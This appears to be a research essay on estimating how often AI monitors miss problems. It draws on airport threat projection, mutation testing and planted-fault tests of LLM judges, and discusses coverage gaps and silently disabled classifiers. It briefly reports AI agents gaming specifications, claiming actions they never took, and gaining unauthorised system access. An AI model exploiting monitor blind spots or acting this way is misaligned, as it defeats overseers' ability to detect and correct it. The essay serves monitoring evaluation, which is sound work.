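Nine people together have more evidence than one, but the average of nine cautious probabilities is still cautious. In one example, about three quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The group correction moved many of these averages above 50%.

The method needs cases with known answers, and the experiment covered only one task, which involved quick visual judgements. Reading an agent's transcript takes much longer and may produce different errors. But the warning about labels probably applies more widely. Epping and colleagues trained an image classifier on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% group, and it missed 24% of the cancerous cells, reproducing most of the labellers' 28% miss rate.

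### When an automated aid gives no warning

An aid that marks suspicious cases can cause two kinds of error in its users, both forms of automation bias. Users make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid gave no prompt.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simple flight simulator. Some participants had only the instruments. Others also had an aid that announced events and was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. The instruments showed the events correctly in both groups, so participants with the aid had the information they needed.

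Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern in mammography. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, along with the output of software that marks suspicious areas. Another 19 examined the same sets without the software. The readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, since the two groups contained different people. Because the researchers chose cases so that the software was wrong on half the cancers, the study shows what can happen when software fails but does not show whether it does more harm than good overall.

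Some reliance on an aid's silence is reasonable. Suppose 1% of cases contain a problem, and an aid flags 90% of those and 5% of acceptable cases. Only about 0.1% of the unflagged cases then contain a problem. A reader who knows these figures should demand nearly ten times as much evidence before reporting an unflagged case, at least if the image is ambiguous. This reasoning doesn't justify the misses in the flight simulator, because the participants' instruments were reliable. With an AI monitor, the right amount of reliance depends on the detection rate, which the monitor's owner usually doesn't know.

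A better aid can also make people less careful. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarises research on automation complacency, in which people check a system less as its failures become rarer. If a company improves its monitor and its reviewers then read unflagged transcripts less closely, the company will lose part of the gain.

The Swedish screening trial described earlier gives some reassurance about current AI, because the benefits of AI there probably outweighed any omission errors. But the trial compared whole screening methods, so its interval cancer rates don't measure how often a radiologist overlooked a cancer that the AI left unmarked. Measuring that would require the same radiologists to read the same unmarked cancers with and without the AI, with enough time between readings to forget them.

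### Do language models show a prevalence effect?

A language model used as a monitor usually reads each transcript in a separate call, with no memory of earlier ones. Given the same instructions and transcript, its chance of missing a problem is the same however many clean transcripts came before, whereas people can get bored or come to expect that nothing is wrong.

Information about prevalence can still reach the model in other ways. Its instructions may state a base rate, and Laubrock's experiment showed that a single sentence stating one can shift a model's judgements by too little or far too much. The mix of good and bad cases among labelled examples in the prompt may also suggest a rate. If a company puts many transcripts into one call to save money, the model can read a long run of clean cases, and perhaps its own earlier verdicts, before it reaches a problem.

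Mao tested three small language models that repeatedly called a software tool, which failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. The experiment measured how much the models wrote about a failure and how confident they said they were, but not whether they detected it, so it doesn't show whether they miss more when failures are rare. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest when 5% of calls failed, averaging 28.4 words. At the three rarest rates, they averaged 17 to 19 words. Reported confidence rose unevenly as failures became rarer. Models that write less about failures may still detect them just as reliably.

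Long transcripts could also produce something like a prevalence effect, since one harmful action among thousands of harmless ones is a rare event. The monitors that Martin and Roger tested missed more dangerous actions after harmless activity was added, but this also made the transcripts longer, so length could explain the extra misses. A cleaner test would give a model batches of equal length, with the same problem in the same position, and vary only how many of the other cases contained problems. If the model flagged the problem less often in mostly clean batches and also raised fewer false alarms, its criterion for reporting a problem would have become stricter, as people's do when problems are rare.

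## What do fake threats in airport X-ray images measure?

Airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of baggage, almost never see a real bomb, so airports can't tell from ordinary work how many bombs screeners would miss. Many airports therefore add fake threats to the images, a method called threat image projection. The system keeps a record of which images it altered, so it can log every fake threat a screener misses.

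### How projection works

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the steps for cabin baggage:

1. The system selects a passenger's bag at random. In their study it selected one bag in 50.
2. It takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat and merges it into the image of the bag at a random position.
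3. The screener has a limited time to report a threat.
4. A message then appears, showing whether the screener caught or missed the fake item. A screener who reports a threat in an unaltered image sees a message that nothing was projected.

After catching a fake item, the screener inspects the same bag again with the fake removed. If the screener flags a bag that had no fake item added, staff search it by hand or test it for explosives.

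Screeners of checked baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the system can show them a stored image of an entire bag, with or without a bomb. Screeners of cabin baggage can see the real bag beside them, so the system can only add a fake threat to the image of that bag.

Airports use projection to measure each screener's detection rate, give feedback, and make threats appear more often, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Under European Union rules, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

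Almost every threat that screeners find is fake, so they may mistake feedback that no fake was projected for an all-clear, even though a real bomb would produce the same message.

### How many projections make a score reliable?

A score's reliability is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals, such as who must retrain, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

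Hofer and Schwaninger estimated reliability by comparing each screener's detection rate on odd and even days:

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Correlation with one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with more data | 0.33 (seven months) | above 0.9 (six months) |

These correlations slightly understate the reliability of the full data, because each compares only one half with the other. Correcting for this raises the seven-month cabin figure to about 0.50, which is still too low to judge individual screeners by.

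Cabin screeners caught nearly all the fake items, so their detection rates differed little. Luck also affected those rates more in the cabin system, because it placed items at random and an item could land in plain view or behind a laptop. In the hold system, each fake bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag.

A much larger study found that cabin scores can be reliable. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability grows with the number of projections. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many projections has reliability

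kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many projections. These are the numbers each screener needed:

| Half-year | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (late 2015) | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last (early 2019) | 189 | 324 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 fake threats in half a year. In the last period, 82% of screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9.

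The requirement doubled because average detection rose above 90%, leaving less room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Exact repeats were probably uncommon. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, so an average screener would have seen a given image only once or twice in four years. But each library showed every weapon from four angles, so screeners would have seen the same weapons more often.

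Reliability shows how well a score ranks screeners, not how precisely it measures one person's detection rate. A screener who catches 80 of 100 fake items could have a true rate from about 71% to 87%. Pooling results from all the screeners would make the average very precise, but it would still overstate how often they detect real items if the fake ones are easier to find.

### What a detection rate leaves out

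Like any detection rate, a projection score needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, but cabin projection can't provide one. If a screener finds a real knife, the system records an alarm on a bag with no projection, just as it would for a false alarm. Screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle.

Screeners may differ widely in how readily they reject bags. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, the rate of alarms when no fake threat was projected ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners. Suppose one screener wrongly rejects 2% of harmless bags and catches 70% of fake threats. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a slope of 0.6 for X-ray searches. At that slope, an equally able colleague who wrongly rejects 19% of harmless bags would catch about 89% of fake threats. A minimum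 score based on detection alone would favour the second screener. Hold systems avoid this problem because they can also show stored bags that are known to be harmless.

### What makes a fake threat hard to see?

A screener's score also depends on which items the system projects, and where. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues examined 16,329 projections from the routine work of about 700 screeners. They then gave 200 screeners at five European sites a controlled test in which each bag appeared once with a threat and once without, which let them calculate d′.

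| Property of the image | Effect on detection rate at work (w) | Correlation with d′ in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item from that angle | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Overlap with other objects | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Opacity (dark areas that X-rays barely penetrate) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Bag size | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Clutter | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

The two columns use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared, and the rankings are the same. The top row warrants some caution because the researchers calculated the difficulty of each item at each angle from how badly screeners did on it, so a link with detection was partly built in.

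Clutter may matter more than the table suggests. When the researchers reanalysed the controlled test to allow for differences between screeners, opacity and clutter together had a large effect. A later study, described below, found that complex bags made threats harder to detect mainly because more objects overlapped them. Training also had a correlation of 0.63 with d′, and it helped most with difficult items and angles.

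### Do the fake threats look fake?

A projected image can contain artefacts, visible signs that the threat was added. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners about the artefacts they noticed at work. The two kinds that stood out were placement artefacts, where the threat appears to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and alignment artefacts, where it sits at an odd angle to everything around it. Some screeners also described unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

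Another 51 screeners then rated 600 projected images from their airport, with at least 12 ratings for each image:

| | In a bag | On loose items in a tray | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement or alignment artefact | 7% | 45% | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 3% | 56% | 26% |
| Either | 8% | 65% | 34% |

These figures include only what screeners could consciously recognise. Few of them had ever seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may have overlooked errors such as a slightly wrong colour.

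Artefacts could distort scores only if they changed how often screeners found the threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this by having 83 different screeners search the same images. They used path modelling, a statistical method that estimates how several linked factors affect an outcome, to separate the effect of artefacts from the effects of overlap, bag complexity and item difficulty.

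Alignment artefacts lowered the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points in the images that had them. Placement artefacts had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that screeners notice an odd angle early in a search, but can notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after they have seen the bomb.

Alignment artefacts distorted the airport's overall miss rate only slightly because they appeared in about one image in six. Without them, the miss rate on projected threats would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody compared the same item in the same bag at different angles.

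Easy bags distorted the score far more. When the researchers left out images of low-complexity baggage, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, so the miss rate nearly doubled. An attacker would probably avoid those bags. So if an airport removed every visible artefact but kept projecting threats onto nearly empty trays, its screeners would still look much better than they are.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6% of images had artefacts. They would still project some onto simple images, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to those.

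### How covert tests differ

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to take a prohibited item, such as a gun or a mock bomb, through security. The item is physically present, so its X-ray image has no projection artefacts. Depending on the design, the test can also assess body searches, hand searches of bags, equipment and procedures, which projection does not measure.

Buser and colleagues compared the two methods using 1,184 covert tests of X-ray screening at their airport. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in projection score, the odds of finding the item rose by a factor of about 1.46. Screeners found 79% of the items on average, so this implies a detection rate of roughly 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the average projection score and 72% for a screener one standard deviation below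 it. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

Projection scores predicted which screeners would find real items, but overstated how many they would find. Screeners detected a higher share of projected threats than of items in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a 90% projection score to detect 90% of real threats.

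A covert-test score depends heavily on how difficult the testers make the task. According to the fitted model in the same study, an average screener at one checkpoint would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of that spread, because the quality-control team reassessed each test's difficulty after the outcome was known. Even so, an airport could change its overall score substantially by running more easy tests or more hard ones.

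This helps explain why American detection rates are so much lower. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers failed 67 of 70 tests. Bach (2017) reported a failure rate of about 80% in a later round. With only 70 tests, the true detection rate for the methods used in 2015 could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, but even 12% is too far below the European airport's 79% for chance to explain the gap. The American testers were specialists who tried to beat the whole checkpoint, whereas the European figure covers only tests of X-ray screening, many of them easy.

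According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, such tests are meant to find weaknesses in the system, not to catch individual officers. When officers begin to detect a method consistently, the testers devise a harder one. The detection rate could therefore stay the same or fall while officers improve.

Covert tests can also be unreliable. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that some testers had repeatedly visited the same airports, where officers might recognise them. According to GAO, TSA later reviewed the results its headquarters and airport staff had collected and found them too unreliable for national analysis. TSA introduced a new programme in 2020 to track detection rates for certain items over time. Records of the projected fake threats also had gaps, and GAO had recommended in 2016 that airports send complete results to the national database.

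| | Projected threats | Covert tests |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | A screener's reading of X-ray images | Officers, and often procedures and equipment too |
| Cases in Buser and colleagues' study | 1,199,838 | 1,184 |
| What sets the difficulty | The image library and random placement | The testers' choices |
| Main sources of error | Artefacts, easy bags, familiar items | Few cases, recognised testers, a changing mix of difficulty |

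### When a projection score can stand for the real miss rate

The mix of difficulty is probably the hardest condition to meet. An airport's miss rate on real threats is

sum over all kinds of threat of (share of real threats of that kind × miss rate on that kind)

Suppose screeners miss 5% of threats in simple bags and 30% in complex ones. If 80% of the fake threats appear in simple bags, the reported miss rate is 10%. If attackers always use complex bags, the real rate is 30%. An airport that records the two rates separately can recalculate the overall rate for any mix it thinks likely, but not for a kind of weapon that is missing from the library.

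Even with the right mix, a projection score can stand for the real miss rate only under these conditions:

- **Screeners treat fake and real threats alike.** Artefacts, familiar images and other clues must not help them find the fakes.
- **There are enough projections.** This applies to each kind of threat as well as to the total, because a large number of easy guns says little about a rarely projected bomb.
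- **The readiness to report stays the same.** A score from a period when screeners rejected many bags won't apply after managers tell them to speed up the queue.
- **The question is only about reading the image.** If a screener spots a bomb but the colleague who searches the bag fails to find it, the projection system has no way to record the failure.

An airport that only wants to compare screeners can relax some of these conditions. Even if the library is too easy for everyone, scores may still rank screeners correctly, provided that the screeners see a similar mix of images and few of them score close to 100%. Comparing one year with another is riskier, because the library changes and screeners become familiar with it.

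## How well do planted faults measure what an AI monitor misses?

An airport knows how many fake bombs its screeners miss because its own system planted them. A company can test an AI monitor the same way, by adding a problem to a transcript of acceptable work and checking whether the monitor flags the altered transcript.

The test can also help a company interpret the flags from its real traffic. The monitor in the first example raised 100 correct flags from a million transcripts, which could have contained 110 problems or 10,000. If the same monitor catches 91 of 100 planted problems, the true total is probably close to 110 (100 ÷ 0.91). If it catches only one, the total is probably in the thousands. Both estimates assume that planted problems are about as hard to catch as real ones, and this assumption is the main point of dispute about the method.

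### Seeded errors and mutants in software

Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, for about half a century. They add known errors to a program before testers examine it. If the testers find 80 of 100 seeded errors and 40 genuine ones, they have probably found about 80% of the genuine errors too. That implies about 50 genuine errors in total, with ten still undiscovered.

Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "greater than" sign in place of "less than". The mutation score of a set of tests is the share of mutants they detect.

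Real mistakes are often more complicated than one changed symbol, so a high score might mean little. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. For each fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding that test also caught mutants that had escaped before, they counted the real fault as coupled to those mutants.

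They found such a link for 73% of the real faults. Better or additional kinds of mutation could probably cover another 32 faults. A mutation tool could not reasonably produce anything corresponding to the remaining 63 (17.6%). In most of those, the programmer had used a faulty algorithm, which no small edit can imitate.

Just and colleagues found that sets of tests with higher mutation scores were also more likely to catch real faults, even after controlling for how much of the program each set ran. This supports using planted faults to compare sets of tests. It doesn't show that tests which catch 80% of mutants also catch 80% of real faults, and the researchers did not interpret the scores that way.

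Earlier, much smaller studies disagreed about how close the two rates are. Andrews (2005) concluded that generated mutants resemble real faults. Another team repeated the analysis on the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

### Comparing each faulty copy with its original

A monitor can have a high detection rate on planted faults without being able to recognise them. One of the two models that Mohammadi tested on the simulated refund desk flagged 297 of 300 faulty transcripts (99%), but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

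Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoids this problem with a measure from Mohammadi's study called paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs and flags only the faulty copy in 60, only the original in 5, both in 20 and neither in 15. Its detection rate is 80%, but it also flags 25% of the originals, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 0.55. The 20 pairs in which it flags both copies don't affect Δ, because the planted fault didn't change the verdict. Δ was −0.01 for the model that flagged almost everything.

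A planted-fault test can be scored as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F), with the false-alarm rate measured on the same transcripts before the faults are added. Using the same transcripts matters because judges flag clean transcripts more often in some tasks than in others. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 clean transcripts with full refunds, but none of 50 from three other scenarios, such as an expired returns period. Without this correction, any fault planted mainly in refund transcripts would have looked easy to detect.

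Raw detection rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the faults. Mohammadi later ran the same judge with the same instructions on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The judge's detection rates on the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination was zero both times.

Δ still depends on the judge's threshold. Two of the models that Ghafouri tested had nearly the same Δ, 0.69 and 0.67. The first caught 71% of faults with 1% false alarms, and the second caught 87% with 13%. The first therefore missed more than twice as many faults, even though its d′ was higher (about 2.9 versus 2.3). The 2.9 is based on only one or two false alarms. A tester should report both rates along with the difference.

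### What six judges caught in clinical transcripts

Ghafouri's transcripts come from MedAgentBench, a test in which AI agents carry out doctors' requests in a simulated hospital record system. An agent might look up a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. Two agents produced 1,260 transcripts. Ghafouri kept only those that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and wrote scripted versions for tasks without a suitable transcript. This gave 193 correct originals, 56 of them scripted.

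A program then inserted one fault of eight possible types into copies of these originals, producing 416 faulty copies. Six models judged every transcript separately. These are their average results when the instructions told them to check each step:

| What the judges saw | Δ when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changed the final answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
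| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged about half of all answers. They couldn't detect even the faults that changed the answer, because they had no patient record to compare it with. Rewording the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

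Adding the agent's reasoning lowered the judges' detection of one type of fault, a misreported clinical value, by 0.18. This suggests that an agent's account of its work can sometimes hide an error, perhaps by making a false value look better supported. Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment had left that question open.

The judges' success varied widely by type of fault. The table gives detection rates with all the evidence in view:

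| Planted fault | Copies | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
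| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The 95% detection rate for skipped lab checks overstates how well the judges could tell faulty transcripts from correct ones. Paired discrimination for faults of this sort was at most 0.74, so the judges must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals. By contrast, the benchmark's own grader passed all 38 transcripts with a skipped check, because it examined only the orders, not how the agent had reached them.

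Misreported values were the hardest to catch. Voting lowered the detection rate, as it did for the students who each missed just over half of the cancerous cells. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had called a transcript safe. Nine of the explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

The model with medical training did worse than the general model of the same size. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which the other five judges always caught.

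If a flag from either the checker or a majority of the judges counts as a detection, the two together caught 97% of the faults. They complement each other well, since the judges caught every wrong code and the checker caught every ignored lab result. For every type of fault except misreported values, one of the two caught all the faults, so the remaining 3% must all be misreported values. That is about 12 of the 60 misreported values, or a fifth.

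The 97% probably overstates what the combination would achieve in a hospital. The checker has rules written for several of the planted faults, such as wrong doses and missing lab checks. It also raised no false alarms on the originals only because Ghafouri had discarded every transcript it flagged. The judges' false alarms would matter much more in real use. If 1% of transcripts contained a fault, only 25% of the best judge's flags would be correct.

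### A comparison of 22 monitors

Researchers can collect or provoke bad behaviour from a model instead of editing finished transcripts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 samples assembled this way, half of them bad responses and half acceptable responses to the same requests. The bad ones include insecure code, wrong answers that follow a misleading hint, and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose.

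They checked that each response really was bad. For the misleading hints, they kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree.

The 22 models tested as monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the bad responses. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). If the models differed only in their thresholds, the correlation would be much stronger. Differences in false alarms account for only about 29% of the variation in misses (0.54²), so the models probably also differ in how well they can tell good responses from bad ones.

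Detection also depended on the kind of bad behaviour. Monitors caught explicit safety violations most easily. Requiring them to quote evidence helped them catch even more of these violations, but false alarms also rose sharply. The requirement helped little with answers swayed by a hint. Yang and colleagues suggest that the hint's influence is spread through the response, leaving no single passage to quote.

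### How many planted cases are enough?

A monitor that catches every planted case may still have a substantial miss rate. Suppose it misses a share m of all such cases, and a tester plants n independent ones. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

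If a monitor misses none of n cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation works because −ln(0.05) is close to 3.

| Planted cases, all caught | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A monitor that catches 50 out of 50 planted faults could still have a miss rate of 6%. A single miss raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of planted faults. Some researchers give a slightly higher limit for a perfect score, such as Mohammadi's 3.6% for 100 cases, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end.

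The limit applies to each kind of fault separately. Ghafouri's majority of judges caught all 18 dose errors, but their true miss rate for these errors could still be as high as about 15%. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of eight kinds of fault, a tester would need about 300 cases of each, or 2,400 in total, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

The cases must also be independent. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught the invented voucher promise all eight times, but the promise was the same sentence each time, so the result is closer to one success than to eight. A tester who creates 1,000 planted cases from five templates may learn little more than whether the monitor can catch those five.

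The same rule applies to false alarms. The step-checking judge raised none on 100 clean transcripts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real transcripts contained a fault, only 55% of its flags would be correct at that rate, compared with all of them at the observed rate of zero.

### From a flag to a person who acts

A planted case measures different things depending on where the tester inserts it. A transcript sent straight to the monitor tests only whether the monitor flags it. One that enters with ordinary traffic can also test coverage, the later filters and the human reviewers.

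According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to include harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. OpenAI also compares its monitor's flags with employee reports, which a later section covers. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

Readers can easily mistake a test of one stage for a test of the whole system. Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication, partly to clarify that an attack exercise had covered one key component of its monitoring, not the full system.

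The whole-chain detection rate is the share of problems that end with a person taking action. It is the product of four rates, each measured on the cases that reach that stage. With invented but plausible figures:

coverage × flagging × filtering × escalation = 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

This company could truthfully publish a flag rate of 90%, even though half of all problems would never lead to action. Perfect flagging would raise the whole-chain rate to only 55%, while a filter that kept 90% of the correct flags would raise it to 64%.

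Multiplying the detection rates of each stage can give the wrong overall rate if each stage was tested on a separate set of cases. The problems that a monitor flags are probably more blatant than the ones it misses, so later filters and reviewers are also less likely to dismiss them. A tester can avoid this error by following the same planted cases through every stage. The reviewers should not know which cases are planted, or they may escalate them more readily than real ones.

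Coverage can matter more than all the other stages. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists sampling rates from 100% of written reasoning in common agent software down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. It also reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At 0.2% coverage, with the other three rates unchanged, a single harmful step would have a 0.1% chance of leading to action. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

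Regular planted cases can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers failed to run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and that the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flags. Nobody received an error message. If staff had sent a planted harmful request by the same route every week, the missing flag would probably have exposed the fault within a few weeks.

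GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three would give an estimate of the whole-chain rate for each type of deployment. GovAI adds that companies must make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, or the figures for human review and escalation mean little.

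### Are planted faults easier to catch than real ones?

The refund desk provides the most direct evidence that planted faults can be too easy to detect. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 cases and checked the transcripts with a rule-based checker, which found 13 faulty ones. In all 13, the model had stopped before finishing the job. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

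A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The planted early stops ended with a holding message to the customer, while the seven real ones that the judge missed ended more convincingly, with an answer that sounded like a resolution.

Planted faults are not always easier to detect than real ones. Andrews found that those inserted by hand seemed harder to detect. The difficulty depends on who creates the cases and how they choose them. Yang and colleagues kept examples of specification gaming only when two experts agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out the most ambiguous cases.

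An easy test can show that a monitor is weak, but a good score on one is much weaker evidence that the monitor is good. If planted faults are easier to catch than real ones, the monitor will miss real faults at least as often as planted ones. Ghafouri's judges missed half of the misreported values even though the transcripts were fairly short and showed the correct value, so they would probably miss at least that share in longer transcripts.

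A monitor may also respond to signs of editing rather than to the problem itself, as airport screeners noticed threats at odd angles. Ghafouri tested for this with 60 copies that contained only harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal. The edits made little difference to the verdicts, so editing alone probably does not explain the main results.

Mohammadi's transcripts contained an artefact that the judge could have used as a clue. In 75 of them, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the right one in its reply. None of the real agent's 20 refund replies had this contradiction. But the judge also caught all 25 refunds that skipped the eligibility check, which had no such contradiction, so it did not need the clue for that kind of fault.

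Planted faults may also differ from real ones in kind or in proportion. A company that knows the kinds can correct for the proportions with the weighted sum used for airport threats. Ghafouri's average judge caught 84% of the planted faults, but it caught misreported values less often than other kinds, and only one in seven planted faults was a misreported value. If half of all real faults were misreported values, the same judge would catch only about 70% of real faults.

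This correction can't be made for kinds of fault that nobody planted, and a monitor that catches one kind may miss another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on insecure code, which is easy to produce in bulk. After training, its miss rate on similar code fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks.

Testers can make their planted cases more realistic by copying problems that have already occurred. This helps with repeats, but the tests cover a new kind of problem only after it has happened. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests of the models had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then added tests for those specific behaviours.

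Comparisons between planted and real faults are also limited to the real faults that researchers know about. Just and colleagues studied faults that developers had found, recorded and could reproduce with an automated test. Mohammadi's 13 were the ones that a rule-based checker could recognise, and that checker could not detect two of the six kinds of fault in the study. Both comparisons leave out real faults that escaped every check, which are probably the least like the faults a tester would think to plant.

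## How can misses in real traffic be estimated by sampling?

Planted faults can only cover problems that a tester has thought of. To learn about the rest, a company can have people read a random sample of the transcripts its monitor did not flag.

Lawyers already do this with documents. In a US lawsuit, each side must search its files and hand over whatever is relevant. Afterwards, reviewers read a random sample of what the search left behind, which lawyers call an elusion test. Elusion is the share of those leftover documents that are relevant:

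elusion = misses ÷ (misses + correct silences)

The textbook *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* describes a study by Blair and Maron that shows why the test is needed. Lawyers in a real case searched until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. They then read a sample of the remaining documents, and the results implied that they had found only about 20%.

For an AI monitor, the sample should come from all stored transcripts, including any that the monitor never received. Otherwise the test won't detect gaps in coverage. Even then, the sample will leave out any activity that nobody recorded.

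### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 998,900 unflagged transcripts from the first example and find no problems. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain a problem, which is about 1,000 misses. The monitor had 100 hits, so its detection rate could be as low as 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%.

More generally, with h known hits and N unflagged transcripts, showing a detection rate of at least d takes about this many clean readings:

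n = 3N × d ÷ [h × (1 − d)]

| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Misses that could remain | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 77% |
| 270,000 | 11 | 90% |

Anthropic's researchers read around 50 transcripts a week, and at that pace the sample in the last row would take a century to read. An exact calculation lowers the sample to about 220,000, because reviewers would be reading a large share of all the transcripts, but that is still impractical. Even a very good monitor, one that caught 95% of problems and missed only five, might not pass. Reviewers would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the five in 220,000 readings, and would then have to read more.

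A small sample can still help distinguish 110 problems from 10,000. If there were 10,000, about 1% of the unflagged transcripts would contain one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those transcripts.

### A low elusion rate can hide a poor search

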